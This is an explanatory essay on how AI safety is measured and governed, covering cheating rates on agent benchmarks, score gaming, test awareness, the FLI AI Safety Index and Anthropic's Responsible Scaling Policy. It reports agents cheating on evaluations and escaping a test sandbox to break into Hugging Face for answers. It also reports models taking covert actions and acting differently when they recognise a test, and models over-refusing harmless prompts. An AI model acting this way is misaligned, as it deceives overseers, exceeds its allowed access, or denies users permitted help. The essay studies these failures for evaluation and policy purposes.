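Gray Swan sets no pass mark. If it did, it could announce in advance when the mark would get stricter, as Euro NCAP does. The table applies a hypothetical schedule to the current results, with limits of 10%, then 5%, then 1%.

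| Model | Cheating rate | Passes at 10% | Passes at 5% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | No | No | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | No | No | No |

This schedule would put pressure on the lowest-ranked developers, but the leading model already passes the final stage. At 1%, a few runs would decide who passes, and the gap between Astra and Sol is too small to mean much. Gray Swan would soon have to add harder scenarios. It could keep some old ones for a few years to show whether a change in a model's rate came from the model or from the test.

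It could also limit the cheating rate in each scenario. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. The first model may be much more dangerous to a customer whose work resembles that scenario. IIHS and Euro NCAP deal with this by requiring a minimum result in each test or area.

Agents also cheat on the tests. In July 2026, InternetUA reports, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, had 22 models attempt 23 hacking tasks and checked every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. One way they cheated was by searching the internet for published solutions. Increasingly severe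 warnings not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the warnings made four cheat more often.

An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two figures come from different runs, but different checking methods probably also contribute to the gap. NIST warned that its review tool could miss cases, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. More careful checking can make a model look worse even if its behaviour is the same.

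### Higher scores without safer behaviour

Training a model on items similar to those in a test can greatly raise its score. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues measured this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. A version of one model trained without data from the site won 23.5% of its comparisons on a test with similar prompts. A version trained on 70% site data won 49.9%, but did no better on a separate test of general knowledge. Chatbot Arena doesn't measure safety, but developers could train on public safety prompts in the same way.

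MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* presents hidden prompts as a safeguard against tuning a model to the practice prompts, but they prevent this only partly. They reveal whether a model has memorised the practice prompts, but a model that has learned to handle that style of prompt would still do well, because the hidden prompts resemble the practice ones.

In MLCommons' jailbreak test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in normal use, six of them by two grades. These results show that a good grade in normal use is a poor guide to behaviour under attack, but, like those of the tougher IIHS side test, they are not evidence of gaming. In a related study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to each model and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

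Developers can also choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Most combinations of model and benchmark had no reported result, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Nearly all of the same developers reported results on standard tests of general ability. They do run safety tests internally, but outsiders can rarely compare the results.

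Some developers also prevent independent test results from being published. MLCommons' French results give grades for three systems and name three others, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose developers had prohibited testing or asked for the results to be left out. A buyer cannot tell whether those systems did badly. Gray Swan avoids this problem by publishing every result, whether or not the developer likes it.

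A model can also score well by refusing too much, since one that refused every AILuminate prompt would have no violations. In *OR-Bench*, published in 2025, Justin Cui and colleagues generated 80,000 harmless prompts that sound as if they might be harmful, and added 600 harmful ones as a check. They tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Much of the apparent safety therefore came with general caution, which makes a model less useful and may push people towards less careful ones. HELM Safety includes a benchmark of this kind, so a model loses points if it refuses harmless requests.

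Models can also appear safe because they misunderstand a request. When Ghosh and colleagues piloted a test that combined pictures with text, some open models avoided harmful answers only for this reason. A more capable version of the same model might understand the request and comply.

General ability can also raise safety scores. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their results on tests of general ability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary increase in ability as progress on safety. A rising score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a developer has worked on safety. The benchmarks can still be useful, since a model that understands a question better may give safer advice.

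Later work has made the same check more precise. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, analyses which abilities each prompt in a benchmark measures. Testers can then drop prompts that mostly measure something other than what the benchmark is meant to test. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that widely used safety benchmarks also understate the risk from users who keep trying, because they test single exchanges.

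### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. For the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which.

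Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. The study measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they behaved differently because of it.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained models to consider rules against covert actions, such as withholding important information, before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

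This is good evidence that training against a known failure can carry over to new tests, but the model's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested. In experiments that varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test and more when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The fall in covert actions is large enough that the training probably had some effect, but the experiments cannot establish exactly how much of the improvement would remain.

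### When training against known failures helps

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues provide more recent evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

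If these methods also work on large models, developers could respond to a new criterion much faster than carmakers can redesign a car. That would improve safety where the measure is sound, but tests would also saturate sooner. The agents had a clear measure for each failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

InternetUA describes August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Taping over a car's seams for a test doesn't make the car more dangerous on the road, but training that rewards a model for fooling a grader may make it less safe in other situations.

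## Grades for AI companies: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies letter grades for how they manage risk in its AI Safety Index. The grades cover matters that testing a model reveals little about, such as who can stop a release or whether employees can safely report a problem. The institute has published four editions since December 2024.

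The institute also campaigns for regulation, and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, also wants a regulator that companies would have to convince before selling a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) presents the grades as a source of "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The insurers behind IIHS save money when cars become safer, whereas the institute's interest is political, because low grades support its case for regulation.

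### How the panel grades

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 criteria, which it calls indicators, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 criteria) covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks such as HELM Safety, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
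- Safety Frameworks (4) covers how well a company's framework identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosures, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

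The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research and news reports. They also send each company a survey, now 35 questions long, about matters companies seldom disclose, such as how they use new models internally. They then give the evidence to a panel of outside experts, whose seven members in July 2026 included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China.

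Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains the reviewer knows well. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The grades are based on absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. But the criteria within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much a missing whistleblowing policy, for example, matters.

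In the table, a dagger marks companies that answered the survey. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) † | C+ (2.66) † |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) † | C+ (2.31) † | C (2.28) † |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) † | C (2.01) † |
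| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) † |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) † | F (0.62) † | D (1.12) † | D- (0.88) † |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) † | D (1.23) † | D (1.17) † | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

No company has ever scored above a C+, so the index is far from saturated.

### Whether the index is a ratchet

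The written criteria have changed but have not steadily tightened. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had 42 criteria, and the next edition had 33. The institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) replaced two one-off security tests with a set of benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety runs on new models, and added three criteria about pledges. The 2026 edition kept all 35 resulting criteria and added two, on serious incidents and military use. The military criterion was not entirely new, because the 2024 edition had one on military applications that the institute later dropped.

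One of the three pledges is the institute's own statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with a campaign run by the organization that grades it. The effect is probably small, because this criterion would make up a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten criteria in Information Sharing equally.

The standard could still rise through the reviewers' judgement. Since December 2025 the institute has given them a summary of what companies should do under the EU's code of practice for AI, and in 2026 it added several American state laws. Reviewers can choose whether to use these as reference points. As the laws become stricter, a reviewer may expect more for a B even though the criteria haven't changed. An AI company cannot look up what a B will require next year, whereas Euro NCAP publishes its minimum scores years ahead.

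This makes small changes in the grades hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, across a boundary that seems to lie at 2.3. (The 2026 edition prints both grades for the same score.) Two reviewers had left the panel since December and one had joined. If four reviewers grade a domain, and one who would have given OpenAI a B is replaced by one who gives it a C, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 OpenAI lost.

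The grades in each domain give some support to several explanations. OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment fell from B to C+, although it now leads that domain and reviewers praised the breadth of its testing. Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount, which could mean that reviewers had come to expect more. But the institute had also begun asking companies about their financial ties to outside testers, and it criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for offering to pay theirs. If OpenAI had done this all along, only the evidence was new. OpenAI had also changed its conduct by weakening its pledge to pause development, yet its grade for Safety Frameworks stayed at C+.

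The institute publishes the evidence for each edition, so it could separate these causes by having the same reviewers regrade old evidence. The table shows how this might work, with invented numbers in the two middle rows.

| What the reviewers grade | When | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The December evidence | December | 2.31 | |
| The December evidence | July | 2.20 | -0.11 from stricter judging |
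| The December evidence, plus facts about that period that emerged later | July | 2.15 | -0.05 from new evidence |
| The July evidence | July | 2.28 | +0.13 from better conduct |

In this example OpenAI would have improved while its grade fell. The method is imperfect because reviewers would remember some of the old evidence and might guess which grades they had given it. The institute currently keeps individual grades confidential, but it could also publish them without names so that readers could compare grades from only the reviewers who took part in both editions.

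### How companies have responded

For the first edition, only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the survey's questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute lowered the Transparency and Communication grade by one step for companies that did not engage, and then cut the survey from 85 questions to 34. Five of eight companies answered the survey in December 2025, and five of nine in July 2026.

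Tegmark cited the increase as a sign that companies care, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The increase may also show that answering had become easier and that refusing had consequences. xAI had answered three times but stopped in 2026. A penalty of one grade step in one domain would lower the overall score by about 0.05, so it would explain little of xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65. xAI also left reviewers with less evidence by not answering, but it could not leave the index, because the institute can grade a company from public documents without its consent.

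Whistleblowing policies are the clearest case of companies publishing something after criticism. When the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in July, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it had done so after news reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised a public version. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy, Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed parts of theirs, and xAI had published nothing.

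Given the timing, the index probably helped, and Tegmark cites Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress. But companies were also facing press coverage and new state laws on AI safety, so nobody can say how much the index contributed. A better test than timing would be whether companies publish the documents the institute asks for sooner than similar documents it does not mention.

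There is even less reason to credit the index with the spread of safety frameworks. In December 2024 three of the six companies had published one, and by July 2026 Meta and xAI had too. But all six had already promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching.

Publishing a policy is also easier than following it. In 2026, reviewers found that several companies had treated whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with their policies. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, but its grade for Governance and Accountability rose from D to D+.

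### Rewards for disclosure

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency. It cannot verify most of what companies report. It also leaves out some important matters, such as how well models are protected from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough for a comparison.

A company can therefore raise its grade by disclosing more. Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* explains that OpenAI moved ahead in July 2025 partly by posting its whistleblowing policy and sharing information for the index. Outsiders need this information, but neither step makes a model safer by itself. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, a strong disclosure score does not show how a model will behave in a particular deployment.

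A detailed safety framework may raise a company's grade even when the company has weakened a promise. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in 2026, and reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, though one said that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Disclosure can have the opposite effect when it reveals a weakness. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It reported that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute advised it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that gave no such explanation may have the same practice or a worse one.

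### What companies object to

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build in the safety controls they need. The objection is partly valid for criteria such as preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very difficult once they have their own copy. It does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework or published whistleblowing policy, since Meta has also released downloadable models and has a framework.

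Other companies have mostly defended their own work without disputing particular grades. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it was working with independent experts on safeguards, and Google pointed to its safety framework. The American Bazaar reported that xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's strong concern about advanced AI. A more relaxed panel might give higher grades, particularly for Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies got an F in 2026. But a strict panel would tend to lower everyone's grade, so the companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades.

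The comparison between countries is less reliable. In July 2025 the institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards voluntary disclosure and self-governance, while Chinese companies work under more binding rules. For the next edition the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng joined the panel. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai's from 0.62 to 1.12. Seven months later the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.88, although reviewers still had the summary and Zeng was still on the panel.

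Such swings suggest that the grades depend heavily on how reviewers treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing, for example, some reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents.

### Two ratings with itemised scores

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if the company's measures are exemplary (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). In July 2025 Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%.

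The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for its Safety Frameworks domain but leaves the grading to its panel. Because SaferAI's weights are fixed, readers can trace a change in the total to particular criteria, which they can't do with the panel's grades. SaferAI's staff still have to judge what counts as exemplary and, like the panel, they depend on what companies write.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 criteria. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same criteria as the first edition, published six months earlier, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

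Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers added criteria for 2025 and made several existing ones harder to meet. The average score fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the change of criteria but concludes that individual companies became much less transparent. The averages also cover different companies, because the 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

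A company's scores on the unchanged criteria show how much of its fall reflects less disclosure on the same questions. Suppose 60 criteria stay the same and researchers replace the other 40 or make them harder. A company's total falls from 60 to 38, and its score on the unchanged criteria falls from 36 to 30. Only six of the 22 points it lost come from the unchanged criteria. The other 16 come from the new or harder ones, and the company may be disclosing as much about those subjects as it did before.

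## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had the highest score in every edition of the AI Safety Index. Outsiders set the criteria for that index. In its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic sets the criteria, judges whether its models have reached a capability threshold, and can rewrite the policy at any time.

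### Safeguards tied to what a model can do

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what much more capable models would require.

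Anthropic's policy set out in advance how requirements would rise, with the timing determined by its models' progress. IIHS, by contrast, looks at which crashes still kill people and then designs a harder test. Anthropic's approach avoided the need to guess years ahead what would be feasible by a given date, as a fixed schedule would require, but it depended on someone being able to tell when a model had reached a threshold.

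Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would have to pause. A pause would be very expensive, so staff had a strong reason to build the safeguards early.

Anthropic (2026) also hoped to influence others. It expected competitors to copy the policy and thought a model reaching a threshold would help persuade companies and governments that the danger was real. At the policy's highest levels, it was counting on governments to help with safeguards that no company could provide alone.

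### The first threshold: ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest skills and resources from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check what users send and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. It says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, and counts this among the policy's successes. Some other companies later introduced similar classifiers.

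Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

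Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and responded by introducing the safeguards as a precaution, which it could do at a reasonable cost. This would be much harder at higher levels. In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from the national security community. A company that must pause until it meets such a standard will either pause for a long time or change the rule.

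Even at ASL-3, activating a safeguard did not guarantee that it worked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes Anthropic's disclosure that month of a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. A car with a similar fault would probably fail a crash test, but nobody outside Anthropic was routinely testing whether its ASL-3 protections were complete.

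### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, the largest revision so far. The table is based mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied pause in development and deployment | No implied pause |
| Levels planned ahead | Two levels beyond current abilities | Only the next capability level |
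| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, for a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
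| What the research threshold requires | A case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards published goals |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic keeps a modest minimum and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but non-binding goals |

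Risk Reports explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are, how well its safeguards work and why it decided to proceed. They also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risk. Anthropic can therefore say it considers the risk from the industry unacceptable while continuing to develop and release models. If it justifies a decision partly by comparing its own risk with the risk from others, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

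Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. It added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how Anthropic trains or deploys later models.

The change to the research thresholds loosened the policy. Anthropic removed the nearer threshold, which had required a detailed safety case, and kept something close to the more distant one, with lighter requirements. It did keep its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 therefore still guards against weakening protections already in place, but does much less to preserve those Anthropic had promised for the future.

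Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its page of current and past versions (Anthropic, 2026) lists four more. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, making five versions in less than five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redactions and review. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, so outsiders can see what it changed. But the policy has no equivalent of Euro NCAP's three-year period in which the rules do not change.

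### Why a company may not declare a threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it partly by arguing that ambitious but achievable targets get work done. ASL-3 took a great deal of effort, but Anthropic could meet it. He argues that the higher levels created the wrong incentives. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, because it might then have to introduce extremely expensive safeguards or pause.

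A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company would lose 20 through scandal, lawsuits and new regulation if its model had crossed a threshold and it had failed to declare this. Declaring the threshold costs C. If p is the probability that the model has crossed it, the company declares when

p × 20 > C

| What the company must do after declaring | Cost (C) | Declares if p is above |
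|---|---|---|
| Introduce achievable safeguards | 4 | 20% |
| Pause until it has safeguards that may be impossible | 18 | 90% |
| Publish its reasoning and pursue non-binding goals | 1 | 5% |

Suppose the evidence is ambiguous and p is 50%. The company declares that the threshold has been reached if it can respond with achievable safeguards, much as Anthropic introduced ASL-3 as a precaution. If it would have to pause, it stays silent on the same evidence. Under lighter requirements like those in version 3.0, it declares early but has to do much less about the danger.

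This resembles the ratchet effect, because in both cases a company avoids a result that would lead to harder requirements. A television maker does this by holding back a better, more efficient set, but an AI company can release its model at full strength and withhold only the finding that the model is dangerous. If the tests are ambiguous, it can do this without lying, by asking for another study and carrying on in the meantime.

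Competition discourages a television maker from holding back, but a close race gives an AI company more reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold, because it would lose sales if it did so and slowed down.

Karnofsky's argument therefore seems sound as a description of the incentives, but it is less convincing as a reason for this particular remedy. Making it less burdensome for a company to declare that its model has crossed the threshold is one way to get an honest answer, but an outside body with access to the company's evidence could also decide. Anthropic argued that it could not yet rely on broad outside review because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could have helped to create such organisations by committing to work with them.

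### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The main complaint about version 3.0 is that Anthropic kept its promise only until keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. Many people had understood the if-then structure as the whole point of the policy. They expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the obligation to stop. Some say they relied on that obligation when making career decisions. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

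Critics also object that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment when it would have to pause. Some point out that Anthropic's leaders stand to make a lot of money if the company keeps up with its rivals. Even leaders who sincerely believe that staying ahead is good for safety would have this financial interest, which is a reason to have someone else check their reasoning.

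Karnofsky replies that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. His earlier writing on if-then commitments did discuss escape clauses, and he saw such commitments mainly as a step towards regulation.

The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version greatly broadened this exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US government.

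The commitment was never unconditional, but that is a weak answer to people who relied on the first version, because ordinary commercial competition would not have counted as an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the escape clause, and says it did so before its models reached the higher levels. That timing fits the critics' complaint, since a promise to pause is easy to make while a pause is unlikely. It does not establish bad faith, because Anthropic may have learned only by then how hard the higher safeguards would be. But whatever its motives, a developer has much less reason to prepare for requirements it can change just before they apply.

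### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the escape clause and be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

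They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have caused an outcry, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release would get much less attention. They are less worried than some critics because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

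According to their comparison, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards under the old policy and lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose two companies both follow the old rule. Each starts with strong safeguards and sees the other doing the same, so both keep them. If both follow the new rule, each starts with weaker safeguards and waits for the other to improve, so neither does. The outcome depends on the starting point, even though the companies may want the same thing in both cases. However, a third company that ignores safety could lead the first two to drop their strong safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it faces a similar situation. It argues that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it slowed down while less responsible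 developers went ahead.

How much this argument justifies depends on what would be lost if Anthropic fell behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which good practices at one company put pressure on others to adopt them. He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in it. But he acknowledges that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A small delay might therefore harm safety less than the argument for version 3.0 suggests.

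Version 3.0 does include one rule that could raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it must make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Like Japan's Top Runner programme, this rule can spread the best existing practice, but only after some company has introduced it.

Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. This concern is reasonable because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But Anthropic cannot have caused every such weakening, since OpenAI, for example, had already adopted a clause on rivals' conduct in 2025.

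### What Anthropic has done since

The Roadmap gives some support to the idea that developers get work done when they set achievable goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties the company had run between April and September.

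That goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, and it concerned a safeguard that matters. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Meeting one goal is also little evidence that Anthropic will meet the harder ones, such as protecting models from theft by states.

The Risk Reports have been more informative than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz changed his mind about their value because the August edition disclosed so much that was new. He discusses, among other things, training on misaligned behaviour while a model was being produced, and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions. Between February and August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

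A company concerned only with its image would probably not have disclosed such things. Still, Anthropic rated none of the four risks in the report higher than "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" even though its best tests in that area had saturated, which made Anthropic less certain of the rating than before.

In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had reached a threshold for AI-assisted research that would double the pace of progress in AI (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had reached the threshold, but it was uncertain.

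If Karnofsky is right, early declarations like this one are to be expected once the consequences are lighter. Under version 3.0, reaching the research threshold committed Anthropic only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose anything that might matter to investors. The declaration is therefore consistent with Karnofsky's argument but not strong evidence for it.

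Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months before the pause, it had removed its implied commitment to pause. The pause counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down once it was free not to.

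However, it does not replace what the critics lost, which was a commitment that covered development as well as deployment and let outsiders know beforehand what would trigger a pause. A company that pauses only general release can still train stronger models and use them internally, where AI that speeds up AI research would have most of its effect. Amodei wrote in the same month that stopping or pausing development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down and proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

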